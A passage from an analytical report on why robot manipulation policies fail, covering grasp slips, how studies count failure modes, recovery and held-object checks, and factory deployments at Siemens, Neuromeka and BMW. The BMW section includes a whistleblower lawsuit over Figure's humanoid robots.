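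Yu and Qiu intended the sorting instruction, "Put the pink block in the plate and remove the others," to test whether a policy connects the words to the right object. But they recorded an unstable grasp in 75 of the 77 failed sorting trials, so the result is poor evidence that the policies can't recognise pink. The task also needs at least three successful pickups in a row, but that alone doesn't explain the low scores. If π0.5 handled each block as reliably as it moved the pen, it would complete three in about 86% of trials (0.95³). Evidently, either the blocks were harder to handle or the policy often chose the wrong one, and it isn't possible to tell which from the published counts.

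### From a slip to an empty delivery

Yu and Qiu sort failures into four modes:

- **Grasp instability:** the gripper never gets a stable hold, or the object slips out later.
- **Repetition loop:** the arm repeats a motion or swings back and forth without making progress.
- **State mismatch:** the policy continues as if the scene were in a different state, for example by transporting an object that it failed to grasp.
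- **Precision misalignment:** the robot does the rest of the task correctly but misses the required position or angle.

In the packing task, the first three can form a chain. Suppose the gripper closes a few millimetres off centre and a snack packet slides out as the arm lifts. The next images show a closed gripper rising from the table. In the demonstrations, that view usually came just before the arm swung toward the box, so the policy outputs a chunk that makes the same movement. The low-level controller carries it out, the gripper opens, and nothing falls. When the arm returns, the packet is still on the table, so the scene looks like the start of a pickup again, and the policy reaches for the packet with the same small error.

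This is a reconstruction from the definitions, because Yu and Qiu publish counts and a few example photographs rather than a log of each trial. The counts fit it well, since all 59 packing trials that the four policies failed are labelled with an unstable grasp, a state mismatch and a repetition loop.

A policy with working cameras may fail to register an empty gripper because it relies on the gripper's reported state instead of the image. *VREgo* (2026), a study of policies that learn from people wearing virtual-reality headsets, offers some evidence for this. The researchers repeated each of a policy's 155 decisions in one episode with altered inputs. When they flipped the input that reports whether the gripper is currently grasping, the next grasp command also flipped in 146 cases. Blanking the camera image did not change the command. This policy kept the gripper closed because the gripper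 was already closed, so an image of empty fingers would have made no difference. One episode of one policy can't establish what happened inside π0.5, but *LIBERO-PRO* describes similar behaviour in simulation. After its researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy still closed its gripper on the air where the bottle usually stood.

Yu and Qiu write that each failed trial receives a single primary failure mode, but their percentages for π0.5 add up to 243%: 91.4% for unstable grasps, 91.4% for loops, 45.7% for state mismatch and 14.3% for misalignment. π0.5's 35 failed trials carry 85 labels, and at least one of those trials has no label. For ACT, the percentages add up to 300%. The figures therefore measure how often each symptom appeared, but not which symptom came first.

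This weakens the paper's main conclusion, that unstable execution is the dominant source of failure for all four policies. Yu and Qiu calculate the execution failure rate by averaging the rates of unstable grasps and loops, and treat state mismatch as a semantic failure (a failure of understanding). By that calculation, ACT has a higher rate of semantic failures (98.1%) than of execution failures (93.4%). Moving an empty gripper to the box also counts as both kinds of failure, even if the whole episode began with one slip.

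### Other ways of counting

Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, labelled only the earliest error in such chains. They tested ACT, π0 and two other VLAs on a two-armed robot, with tasks such as wiping a dish and unzipping a bag, and ran some further tests in simulation. They then replayed the logs and videos to find where each failure began. A bad grasp came first in 32% of cases, a badly timed release or placement in 18%, and gradual drift from the intended path in 15%. The two weaker VLAs brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but often missed the object by less than a centimetre.

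These percentages describe 180 failures. At the success rates in the paper, the real-robot trials alone would have produced more than 1,700 failures, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 180. Some of the rates are also odd. For example, they report 87% success in one set of 50 trials, but 43 successes would be 86% and 44 would be 88%.

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) provides a third count, based on 150 failed episodes cut into 424 video segments, each showing one attempt. A vision-language model drafted the labels, and people reviewed and corrected them. The grasp failed in 63.0% of segments, and in 22.6% the robot attempted nothing. The robot released the object too early in 16 segments and dropped it during transport in only one, so grasps in this sample rarely failed after the start.

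Zheng and colleagues say they counted only the earliest meaningful failure in each episode, to avoid counting repeated attempts. But their table lists 424 "failed episodes", and they sampled only 150 episodes. The numbers make sense only as counts of attempts. If so, an episode with five missed grasps adds five to the total, which inflates the share of any error that the robot tends to repeat.

| Study | What gets a label | Share with a failed grasp | Next most common |
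|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Qiu | Each failed trial, usually with several labels | 91–100%, depending on the policy | Repetition loop, 91–100% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each failure, by its earliest error | 32% | Release or placement timing, 18% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Each attempt, apparently | 63.0% | No attempt, 22.6% |

The definitions also differ. Yu and Qiu use one label for both missed pickups and later slips, while Tien-Smith and colleagues separate grasps that fail before transport from drops during transport.

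Even with identical definitions, the choice of test would affect the result. *VG-Steer* (2026) reports two studies with the same base policy on a real robot. When the researchers moved the objects to new positions, all 31 failures were missed grasps. When they varied the task, 11 of 16 failures were grasps of the wrong object. Hickok found that the test mattered in a similar way in 906 trials on the SO-101 with GR00T-N1.6, trained on real demonstrations. In tasks that required a particular arrangement, 69% of the failures with familiar objects were placement errors. With kinds of object absent from training, 74% were wrong choices or failed grasps. Grasping is a common weak point in all of these studies, but none gives a share of grasp failures that would hold for robots in general.

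### What the images leave out

Whether a grasp holds depends mostly on quantities that a camera doesn't measure. In the simplest case, two fingers press on opposite sides of an object of mass m, each with force N, while the arm lifts it with upward acceleration a. If μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the object stays in place as long as

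2μN ≥ m(g + a).

To keep a 100-gram snack packet with a friction coefficient of 0.3 from slipping, each finger has to press with at least 1.6 newtons. If the packet is greasy and the coefficient falls to 0.15, the required force doubles to 3.3 newtons. Lifting with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared adds another 20%. A greasy packet and a dry one may look identical in the image, which also does not show how hard the fingers press. If the fingers grip the packet away from its centre of mass, its weight can also rotate it out of a grip that would otherwise be strong enough.

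Slip often begins with a small movement between the finger pads, where no camera can see it. Pressure sensors in the fingertips could detect that movement directly. Yu and Qiu describe recordings of camera images, instructions and motor commands, but don't mention touch data.

Compliance, or bending and giving way under load, makes the contact harder to predict. A soft packet flattens between the fingers, so the distance between them is a poor measure of how firmly they hold it. The arm gives way too, and one degree of play in a joint at the base moves the gripper by about five millimetres at a reach of 30 centimetres. That is about half the distance by which Zhang and colleagues' robot missed. *Simple-to-Complex Structured Demonstrations for Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern on another low-cost arm. The policy usually located the block and began to grasp it,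 and the researchers attribute the failures that followed to the hardware's limited precision.

The object can also move before the gripper closes. In *VREgo*, the cube had shifted by a median of 1.5 centimetres by then, which can put an older action chunk off target.

A related problem is that the gripper and the object block the view of the places where they meet. In a simulated episode from *World Action Agent* (2026), a system built on a vision-language model judged that both fingers overlapped the sides of a pudding box. A side view shows that the box was offset from the fingers, and the gripper closed on nothing. The system recognised the miss in the next observation but did not correct the estimate that had caused it, and it kept making similar attempts until the episode ran out.

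Simulators also leave out some of these effects. Hickok's simulated objects are all rigid, and the best policies put a single object in a bin in 90 to 93% of simulated episodes. π0.5, trained only in simulation for this test, completed 8 of 45 episodes across all tasks on the real arm, compared with 22 in simulation. Another policy put the object in the bin in all nine simulated episodes but only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes most of the trouble with the bin to the real one being much lighter than the simulated one, so that it moved when the robot knocked it.

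A robot can reduce slipping by squeezing harder, but too much force damages the object. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) compared the grip force of several VLAs with a damage threshold for each object and found that many successful episodes exceeded it. Walnuts and plums survived every recorded grasp. A cherry tomato has a much narrower range of forces that hold it without crushing it, and a policy that receives only images can only estimate that range.

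### How often a policy recovers

Yu and Qiu define the recovery rate as the share of failure events after which the policy restores a valid state and continues the task. π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 failure events (30.8%), Wall-X from 8 of 39 (20.5%), ACT from 2 of 31 (6.5%) and SmolVLA from 1 of 31 (3.2%). Six of π0.5's eight recoveries came in the packing task, where it succeeded 11 times, so retries may have accounted for more than half of those successes. In colour sorting, the four policies together recovered from 1 of 39 failure events.

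The denominators don't fit the definition. If every failure event counts as an opportunity to recover, π0.5 must have had at least 35 opportunities, because it failed 35 trials, so Yu and Qiu evidently left some failures out. If each failed trial counts as one unrecovered failure, and each recovery happened in a separate successful trial, the recovery rate falls to 8 of 43 (19%) for π0.5 and 8 of 47 (17%) for Wall-X. π0.5's lead over Wall-X then nearly disappears, while SmolVLA remains far behind at 1 of 55 (2%).

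One likely cause of low recovery rates is that clean demonstrations contain few recoveries. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes this problem in the winning entry to a contest on 50 simulated household tasks. The team built its policy on π0.5 and trained it on 10,000 demonstrations without recoveries. Closing the gripper on empty air was one of the most common failures. The robot often got stuck with its fingers shut because the data almost never showed a closed gripper reopening.

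The team added a simple rule outside the policy. If the gripper was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in the training data, the software treated the grasp as failed and opened the gripper fully. The team reports that this roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common, but doesn't give the underlying counts. The rule also relied on a separate prediction of the current stage.

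Further training has had mixed results. With trial-and-error training in simulation, *RoboHarness-RL* (2026) reduced the number of failed episodes in which the robot never closed its gripper or never placed an object it held, from 58 to 8. Episodes that ended with the gripper closed on nothing fell only from 20 to 18. Zheng and colleagues improved grasping more by training a second action generator on failed attempts and using it to steer the policy away from similar motions. On a real arm, this raised the number of successful pickups of a yellow cube from 25 to 46 out of 50.

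A second model can also supervise the policy. Hickok used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to plan and to locate and place objects, and a VLA called Galaxea 0.5 to grasp them. The language model checked the VLA's results from time to time and could start a recovery or take over. On 60 simulated episodes, the pair succeeded in 85%, against 53% for Galaxea 0.5 alone. On the real arm, the pair succeeded in 29 of 45 episodes, against 24 for Galaxea 0.5 alone. This smaller difference could be chance, and the median episode took 197 seconds instead of 38. These totals also don't show how much of the gain came from noticing failed grasps, because the language model also did the placing. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) isolates recovery better, with tasks that begin after a missed grasp. For example, the robot might start with an empty gripper beside a bottle of juice on a shelf and have to lift the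 bottle and hold it for three seconds.

### Requiring a held object before transport

A check between the model and the motors could not have prevented the slip, which depended on the contact between the gripper and the object. But moving the empty gripper to the box takes a separate command, which a rule could block by requiring the gripper to hold something before the arm leaves the pickup point.

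The simplest evidence is the width of the gripper. If the fingers close completely, they are probably empty, and *RoboHarness-RL* uses this criterion to classify grasps. *AGM* (2026), a system that verifies each step of a policy's task, treats the width only as a sign that a grasp may have occurred. It then tracks the object in the camera image and confirms the grasp if the object rises with the gripper. In its failure analysis, *CodeActionBench* (2026) counts a grasp only if both fingers touch the object, the gripper and object each travel at least three centimetres, and their relative position changes by no more than three centimetres. Tests that track motion require a short lift, so the rule would have to permit the lift and block only the transport that follows.

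*Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) includes a fuller version in simulation. The transport phase begins only after a confirmed grasp, and a second model compares the held object with a picture of the intended one. If they don't match, the controller opens the gripper, raises it by five centimetres and lets the VLA try again. Another monitor detects any command to open the gripper while it is still more than eight centimetres from its destination. This monitor covers the early releases that Zhang and colleagues found, which a rule about the start of transport would miss.

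π0.5's results in the Hiroshima trials allow a rough estimate of what the basic rule could achieve. Of its 35 failed trials, 16 carry the label for state mismatch, the only one of the four that includes transport after a failed grasp. If the labels are complete, the rule had nothing to block in the other 19. Five of the 16 come from colour sorting, where the gripper may have held the wrong block, and the basic rule would let a wrong block pass. The remaining 11 are stronger candidates (nine from packing and two from putting the pen in its holder), but even they may include other false assumptions, such as treating the box as full while a packet is still on the table. The rule could therefore have applied to at most 16 failures, or 46%, and probably to 11 or fewer.

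Blocking the motion would not have completed any of these tasks, so the success rate would have stayed at 45 of 80. Suppose the rule also triggered a new attempt, and that these attempts worked as often as π0.5's recorded recoveries, 8 times in 26. About five of the 16 failures would then become successes, for a total of 50 of 80, or 62.5%. This estimate is generous, because these are trials in which π0.5 had not recovered by itself, and all nine packing failures already involved repeated motions. A useful retry would have to change something, such as the approach angle or the estimated position. After two or three misses, the robot should probably stop and call a person. (Oscillating commands can also warn of such a loop, as a later section explains.)

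In these trials, the wasted trip to the box was a task failure. Yu and Qiu do not report contact forces or damage. Continuing after a failed grasp matters more when a later step depends on the object. If a robot fails to grasp a cup meant for a coffee machine and still presses the button, hot coffee runs onto the counter. A rule that stopped the robot after the failed grasp would prevent the spill, though it would not get the cup to the machine.

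The rule can also raise false alarms. A thin object, such as the corner of a plastic film, may leave the fingers so close together that the gripper appears empty. If the software responds by opening the gripper, as the contest team's rule did, the robot drops an object it was holding securely. An arm that pauses with an empty gripper is usually safe, so a false alarm does little harm if the robot only stops. Lowering the gripper to the table before opening it would be safer.

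## Packing bags at a Siemens factory

At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, one packing job is to take a transparent bag from a pile and put it into a cardboard box that already holds a product. The bag contains a user manual and a connector cable. It has to go into the space left in the box, with nothing sticking up above the product, so that the box can close flat. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes Siemens' attempt to teach this job to π0.5. The deployment fell short, which companies rarely report, and the paper breaks down the errors.

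### Ten hours of demonstrations

The robot had two UR7e arms, a common industrial model, with two-finger grippers and custom fingertips for handling plastic bags. It had a camera on each wrist and a third on the work cell. The team installed light panels and fixed the box and the bin in place, which removed much of the variation that had caused problems for π0 in the Pennsylvania kitchen.

After about 900 practice episodes in a Siemens laboratory, the team had roughly two weeks in the factory, where it recorded 2,535 demonstrations totaling about ten hours, an average of 14 seconds each. The first round (693 episodes) was an easier version of the job. The bin held fewer bags, the contents of each bag had already settled at one end, and the gripper could reach every bag without moving it first. The second round (199 episodes) added bags that the robot had to shift before it could grasp them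 safely, for example because they lay against the wall of the bin. The third (1,401 episodes) used dense piles of scrambled bags, as in production.

After each round, the team removed faulty recordings (less than 5%) and fine-tuned the original π0.5 on everything collected so far. The next round could start only once the policy succeeded in at least 70% of test episodes. Between rounds, the operators also recorded 242 recoveries from failed grasps, multiple pickups and poor placements. They steered the robot into these failures themselves, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the staged failures may not match the ones the policy gets into by itself.

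### Changing the task to suit the policy

A person doing this job would shake the bag so the contents drop to the bottom, then curl it to fit the cavity. The team gave up both steps. Curling took more dexterity than the operators could manage consistently by teleoperation. Shaking was also hard to demonstrate consistently because it is fast, and it requires memory, which neither π0 nor π0.5 has.

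During a shake, the hand passes through the same height on the way up and on the way down, and the two images look nearly the same, so they don't show the policy which way the hand was moving. The policy also has no record of how many shakes it has done. Suppose every demonstration contains five shakes and the contents don't visibly change. The image after a shake is then followed by another shake four times out of five, so the best a memoryless policy can learn is to stop with a probability of 1/5 after each shake. It would stop after a single shake in 20% of cases and go on past ten in about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

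Physical Intelligence has observed the same problem in other repetitive tasks. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave π0.6 two kinds of memory, a short series of past camera frames and a running summary in words. Without the frames, the robot could lose track of how long it had been washing a plate or wiping a surface, and carry on indefinitely. When asked to add a certain number of scoops of coffee, the policy without memory had to guess whether to add another. Memory might therefore make shaking possible, as Zhu and colleagues hope, but the frames in *MEM*'s pretraining are a second apart. At several shakes per second, they would show how long the arm had been shaking but probably not which way it was moving.

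In the final version of the task, one arm lifts a bag by an empty part so that gravity pulls the contents down, then puts the bag into the cavity. The other arm pushes in anything that protrudes and presses the bag flat. This version is easier to demonstrate, but gravity alone settles the contents less reliably than shaking, so the second arm has more to correct.

Delay in the control link affected the demonstrations too. The operators steered the arms with the motion tracking of a virtual-reality headset. If the arm moves at 20 centimetres per second and the operator sees it 100 milliseconds late, it is already two centimetres from where it appears to be. The operator overshoots and corrects, the recording contains both movements, and the policy learns to imitate them. Zhu and colleagues therefore put considerable effort into making the controls smooth and responsive, partly by filling in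 the gaps between the operator's commands to produce the 500 commands per second that the arms expect. (They also found real-time chunking, a method for joining successive action chunks that a later section explains, critical when the policy was in control.)

### How often the robot failed

The final evaluation had three trials, each with a bin of 30 randomly placed bags. The contents of the bags had already settled in the first trial, which helped the robot, but not in the other two. The robot had one minute per attempt, and the team removed the bag after each attempt, successful or not.

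Zhu and colleagues write that the success rates "did not meet expectations" but don't publish them, though they can be estimated from the error percentages. In the third trial, two kinds of error each appeared in 7.7% of failed episodes. A trial could have at most 30 failures, so 7.7% must be 1 in 13 or 2 in 26. Thirteen failures in each of the two unconstrained trials would reproduce every published percentage. The robot would then have packed about 17 of 30 bags correctly in each, or 57%. For the two trials combined, with 34 successes in 60 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 44 to 68%. Its upper end is just below the 70% that the team had required between rounds.

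The counts in this table assume 13 failures per trial. Twenty-six failures per trial would also fit the percentages, but would mean a success rate of only 13%. That seems less likely for a policy that had passed the 70% threshold on easier versions of the task, though the published figures don't rule it out.

| Error | Share of failed episodes | Implied count, out of 26 | Earliest practical check |
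|---|---|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% | 17 | After placement, before the box closes |
| Several bags grasped | 23% | 6 | After the lift, by weight |
| Bag not fully inserted | 15% | 4 | After placement |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | 4 | After the grasp |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes contained more than one error.

The error analysis leaves out the first trial, in which the bags arrived with their contents settled. Comparing that trial with the other two could have shown how much the missing shake mattered. If the first trial had far fewer boxes with a cable on top of the product, better settling would be the obvious next improvement.

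### How each error arises

The most common error happens at the end of the task, when the second arm should push the remaining accessories into the cavity. Sometimes the policy doesn't detect them, because they are small or hidden under the manual. In other cases it pushes but the part doesn't move, such as when the hook of an Ethernet cable caught on the manual. No check of the arm's commands would detect this, because the command is the same whether or not the cable is caught.

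The result is much easier to check than the command. Zhu and colleagues require everything to lie below the plane in which the box closes, so a light beam across the box at that height could detect a protruding manual or cable. The beam might pass through the transparent film, but the film is the part most likely to flatten when the lid comes down. This check can't prevent the error, but it can stop the next machine from trying to close the box.

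The policy sometimes lifts two or more bags together because the bags are transparent and it fails to distinguish their borders. Clear film mostly shows whatever lies behind it, so the border between two overlapping bags may be visible only as a thin crease or reflection. A second model examining the same images before the grasp would have the same difficulty. A depth camera might not solve the problem either, because plastic film is thin and reflective, and Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found depth measurements unreliable on the thin and reflective parts of an electric motor in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*.

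Weight gives a clearer signal after the lift. If all bags have the same contents, two weigh twice as much as one, and the acceleration of the lift would change the measured force by much less. A bag of 100 grams pulls with about one newton, which may be too little for the force sensor in an industrial arm to measure accurately. A scale under the bin could work better, because its reading would drop by the weight of one bag or two once the gripper was clear. If the arm had lifted two, the software could block the transport to the box and have the arm put the bags back, much like the held-object rule in the previous section.

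Incomplete insertion has two causes. One is a poor camera view. When the arm brings the bag to the box, the wrist camera sees the cavity from an extreme angle and much of the view is blocked, so the policy can misjudge where the bag should go. Zhu and colleagues attribute a large proportion of all failures to poor camera views and suggest using the idle arm's wrist camera for a second view. That would give the policy better information, and a check could use the same image to compare the bag's position with the cavity's before the gripper opens. The other cause is an earlier grasp at a bad angle, which leaves the bag hanging crookedly.

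Those poor grasps begin in the bin, when the fingers don't reach deep enough to catch a bag, when they grip it at an angle that makes it unstable as the arm moves it, or when the policy can't find an empty part of the bag to hold. In the last case, the gripper may pinch the cable or manual through the film, so gravity can't pull that item to the bottom. This could be one way a poor grasp leads to contents left on the product, although the published categories don't show which error came first. An image of the hanging bag, taken by the other arm after the lift, could show both faults while the robot still has time to try again.

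### The cost of a badly packed box

The recorded errors are mostly quality failures. A cable that lies too high in a box endangers nobody, and the study reports no injuries or damage. Some of the motions could do harm under other circumstances. An arm can hit the wall of the bin, which is why the team taught the policy to reposition bags, and the second arm presses down on a finished product with a force that the study doesn't report. But position limits and a collision filter would have missed nearly all of the recorded errors, because the arms stayed within their permitted range and touched the objects they were supposed to handle.

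How serious such an error is depends on what happens next. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), a study of warehouse robots that lift items with suction cups, treats a missed item as a fairly minor failure if it stays undamaged in its container, because the robot can try again. An item on the floor may need a person to remove it or may get in the way of other robots, and picking several items at once causes further errors downstream. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) adds that a package needing human help can block the whole work cell. In Erlangen, a missed grasp would be a minor error, but two bags in one box would be serious if the box still closed, since the mistake could then reach the customer.

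A robot that needs frequent help may save no labour. In *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, Kahn (2026) reports that Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, thinks a robot often stops making economic sense if a person has to step in even once an hour. If the Siemens robot failed 26 times in 60 attempts and took its full minute for each, it would fail 26 times an hour. At that pace, it would need a success rate above 98% to fail only once an hour. Pushing a cable back into the cavity probably takes a worker about as long as packing the bag would have. If so, at the inferred failure rate of 43%, the robot would save about 57% of the work, minus the time spent looking for bad boxes.

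### Results from other production lines

The best comparison with published counts comes from a motor factory in Pohang, South Korea. Kim, Nguyen and their colleagues work for Neuromeka, the robot maker that runs the factory. Their robot inserted three cables into each motor and soldered them, which people at that station had previously done by hand. Over 5 hours and 10 minutes, it completed 322 of 324 operations (99.4%) on 108 motors. Both faulty joints involved the black cable, so they were presumably on different motors. That would mean 98.1% of the motors left the station without a fault.

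Neuromeka used learned policies only for the parts of the job that vary, such as guiding a flexible cable into a hole. A conventional program controlled the order of the steps and replayed fixed motions for the rest. The team also tested a fine-tuned π0.5 on the three learned subtasks, with 150 trials each. It did worse than Neuromeka's specialised controllers, which succeeded in over 99% of trials on every subtask. In grasping, it often reached the motor but held it at the wrong angle. But it had less than 20 minutes of training data per task, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform with ten hours of data.

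The Neuromeka robot had the same trouble with camera views as the one in Erlangen. A cable stuck at the edge of its hole looks almost the same in the images as one that has gone in. Kim and colleagues at Neuromeka therefore put a force sensor under the motor. When the force rises too high, the arm pulls the cable back a few millimetres and tries again.

People still had to help about once an hour. A worker cleared a jam in the solder feeder, the robot stopped twice because someone had forgotten to load cables, and an operator repaired the two bad joints, which took about 47 seconds each. This would be too often by Wulfmeier's rule of thumb, but the repairs added only about 0.5% to the production time because an operator already came to the station every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload it. An intervention evidently delays production less when somebody is nearby anyway.

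Other companies give less detail. In partner reports published by Physical Intelligence (2026), the robotics company Ultra says π0.6 packed customers' orders for a full shift at "96.4% autonomy", with remote staff stepping in when the policy failed. If that percentage refers to time, people would control the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra doesn't break its failures down by cause. Nomagic says that a VLA roughly halved the interventions its robots caused at a Swiss online retailer. According to Kahn, the company concedes that the VLA doesn't reach 99.9% success by itself, and it relies on older, conventional software to catch the errors. Company figures for humanoid robots are in a similar range. Verdict's *Siemens trials humanoid robot* reports a figure above 90% for moving containers at Siemens' Erlangen factory. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots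 in auto factory* (2026) reports 98% at a nut-loading station in a Xiaomi car factory, up from 90.2% four months earlier.

Physical Intelligence also tested a policy on folding, labelling and stacking cardboard boxes in a factory setting. *π∗0.6* (2025) reports about 90% success at both folding and labelling within ten minutes, after two rounds of further training that each used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Most failures occurred because the robot ran out of time. A timer can detect those failures, but detecting a cable on top of a product requires an inspection.

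A check can also happen too early, as it did with two bad joints in Pohang. Each time, the cable caught on the edge of the hole, bent, and then snapped in. The cable was briefly in the right position while it was still vibrating, and the software that checked the insertion ended the step then. The cable then settled only partway in. The faults remained until an operator inspected the motors. Neuromeka has since changed the rule so that the cable must appear fully inserted for a continuous half second, and the new rule caught every premature stop in later stress tests. A height check on the Siemens box would need a similar delay, because a bent cable can spring back up after the arm lets go.

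## A humanoid loading sheet metal at BMW, and the dispute over its force

In the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, workers take sheet-metal parts from racks and place them on a fixture, a frame that holds the parts while industrial robots weld them together. During 2025, Figure 02, a two-legged humanoid robot made by the Californian company Figure AI, did this job on one line. Figure and BMW have both reported on the trial, but neither gave an error rate. The most serious claims about the robot's force come from a former Figure employee who is suing the company.

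### Targets and totals

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts loaded over 11 months. The company aimed for an 84-second cycle, including 37 seconds for loading. It also aimed to place all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles per shift, without anyone having to pause or reset the robot. The robot had two seconds to place each part within five millimetres of its target position.

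These are targets. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met them.

At three parts per cycle, loading 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, which matches the 30,000 cars Figure says the robot helped build. Over 1,250 hours, that averages about 150 seconds per cycle, nearly twice the target. The robot may have worked faster than that, because the hours could include time spent waiting for parts or for the welding robots.

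No such check is possible for accuracy. At 150 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so a robot that only just met the accuracy target would misplace a part in two or three cycles per shift, or about 300 over the whole trial. To also meet the target of zero interventions, the robot or the line would have to deal with most misplaced parts without human help. Welding fixtures commonly have sensors that confirm a part is seated before the clamps close, which would catch a bad placement after the robot lets go but before the weld. With 30,000 cycles, Figure could calculate its error rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so a lack of data can't explain why it hasn't published one.

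At ten hours per shift, the trial's 1,250 hours come to 25 working weeks. This fits the "six months of daily runtime" mentioned elsewhere in Figure AI's account better than 11 months of full shifts. A likely reason is that the robot had only practised outside production hours until some time in March 2025, as a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025). It then moved to live production, with a single robot doing the same limited job. In February, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had described a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" at BMW.

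BMW Group concluded from the trial that humanoid robots can safely perform precise, repetitive work, including positioning parts to the millimetre, but it gave no success or intervention rates. The trial also led to revised safety concepts with additional barriers and partitions, according to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026). Fortune reported that the robot placed its parts inside a contained work cell. BMW's safety claim therefore applies to a robot that worked largely apart from people, and it is weak evidence of how the same robot would behave next to someone.

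It is also unclear how much of the work a learned policy did. Figure has developed its own VLA, Helix, but in its report on the BMW trial it credits "hand-eye coordination algorithms" and calibration tools and does not mention Helix. A learned policy, conventional software or the hardware could have caused any misplaced parts.

### The next job at Spartanburg

In June 2026, BMW Group (2026) announced a different job for the successor model, Figure 03. The robot takes unsorted parts from large containers and puts them into a trolley in the order assembly workers will need them. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the assembly line.

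Choosing the wrong part matters more here than at the welding fixture, where a part in the wrong place probably wouldn't fit. A part in the wrong slot of the trolley could reach a worker building a different version of the car. A check could prevent this by using a printed code or a camera image to compare the part with the production order while the robot is still holding it. The order is already in the plant's computers, so this check, unlike those for the wrong white cup in *Spa-Bench*, wouldn't have to infer what the robot was supposed to do.

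Adcock says that Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands, cameras in its palms, and soft components designed for safety. The touch sensors and palm cameras could supply information that the cheap arms in the Hiroshima trials lacked, since a palm camera can see an object that the hand hides from the robot's head. Neither company has reported test results for these features. Ulrich Wieland, the plant's head of logistics, told the New York Times that the robots are "still slower than humans" but that development is moving quickly, according to AutoSpies' *Walking And Talking Robots Are Coming To The Factory Floor*.

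### A correct command and a faulty forearm

Figure did disclose that the forearm was the earlier model's most common site of hardware failure at BMW. It had to fit three directions of movement into a small space, where heat is hard to remove. It also contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, and cables that flexed as the wrist moved.

Suppose the robot is holding a metal panel over the fixture and the policy correctly outputs a small wrist rotation to level the panel. The main computer sends the target angle to the forearm, but if the board has overheated or a cable has cracked from repeated bending, the message arrives late or not at all. The wrist might then hold its previous angle or go slack, depending on how the engineers programmed the motor to respond to a lost signal. An error of half a degree moves the far edge of a 60-centimetre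 panel by five millimetres, which is the entire tolerance.

Heat can cause a similar error even when every signal gets through. Motor controllers usually reduce the current when a motor gets too hot, to protect its windings. Less current means less torque, so a wrist that could hold a panel level at the start of a shift may let it sag later.

Checking the command would not reveal either problem, because the command is correct. The controller can detect a fault by comparing the requested joint angle with the measured one, but only after the joint has failed to move as it should. Overheating can be caught earlier because heat builds up over minutes, whereas a cable can break mid-lift without a similar warning. A check that reads the motor temperatures could prevent another cycle from starting when the forearm is close to its temperature limit, while the robot's hands are still empty.

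For Figure 03, the company removed the board and the flexing cables, so each wrist motor's controller communicates directly with the main computer and there are fewer parts to fail. Figure AI describes the hardware failures at BMW as minimal but gives no count, and it doesn't report whether any of them caused the robot to drop a part.

### The Gruendel lawsuit

On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. He claims that Figure fired him for warning executives about its robots. A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

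Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that he measured how hard the robot could hit in July 2025. He claims that it moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force at which a person begins to feel pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (about six millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door.

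According to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blogger's summary of the filing, Gruendel also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, and that a robot once came within two feet of kicking a person in the head. He claims that Figure abandoned work on certifying its emergency stop, and that it removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

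None of these reports mentions an injury. They concern Figure's own premises, although most of the complaint is about Figure 02, the model BMW used.

Some of the allegations are specific enough to check, including whether the refrigerator door was damaged. The impact tests should have produced recordings, and Gruendel says he sent his warnings to Adcock on Slack. He also received a raise and a favourable review in the summer of 2025, weeks before Figure fired him on 2 September, which casts some doubt on the company's explanation. But he is seeking damages, so he has an interest in making the danger look serious. In June 2025, he also publicly praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", though that post was about the robot's battery.

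Gruendel claims that Figure had no system for reporting incidents when he arrived and that near-misses later went untracked. If he is right, even full access to Figure's files would not show how often its robots malfunctioned near people.

Figure had not yet filed a response when Mike Kalil published his account, and no court had weighed the evidence. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel wants a jury trial.

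### From a pain limit to a speed limit

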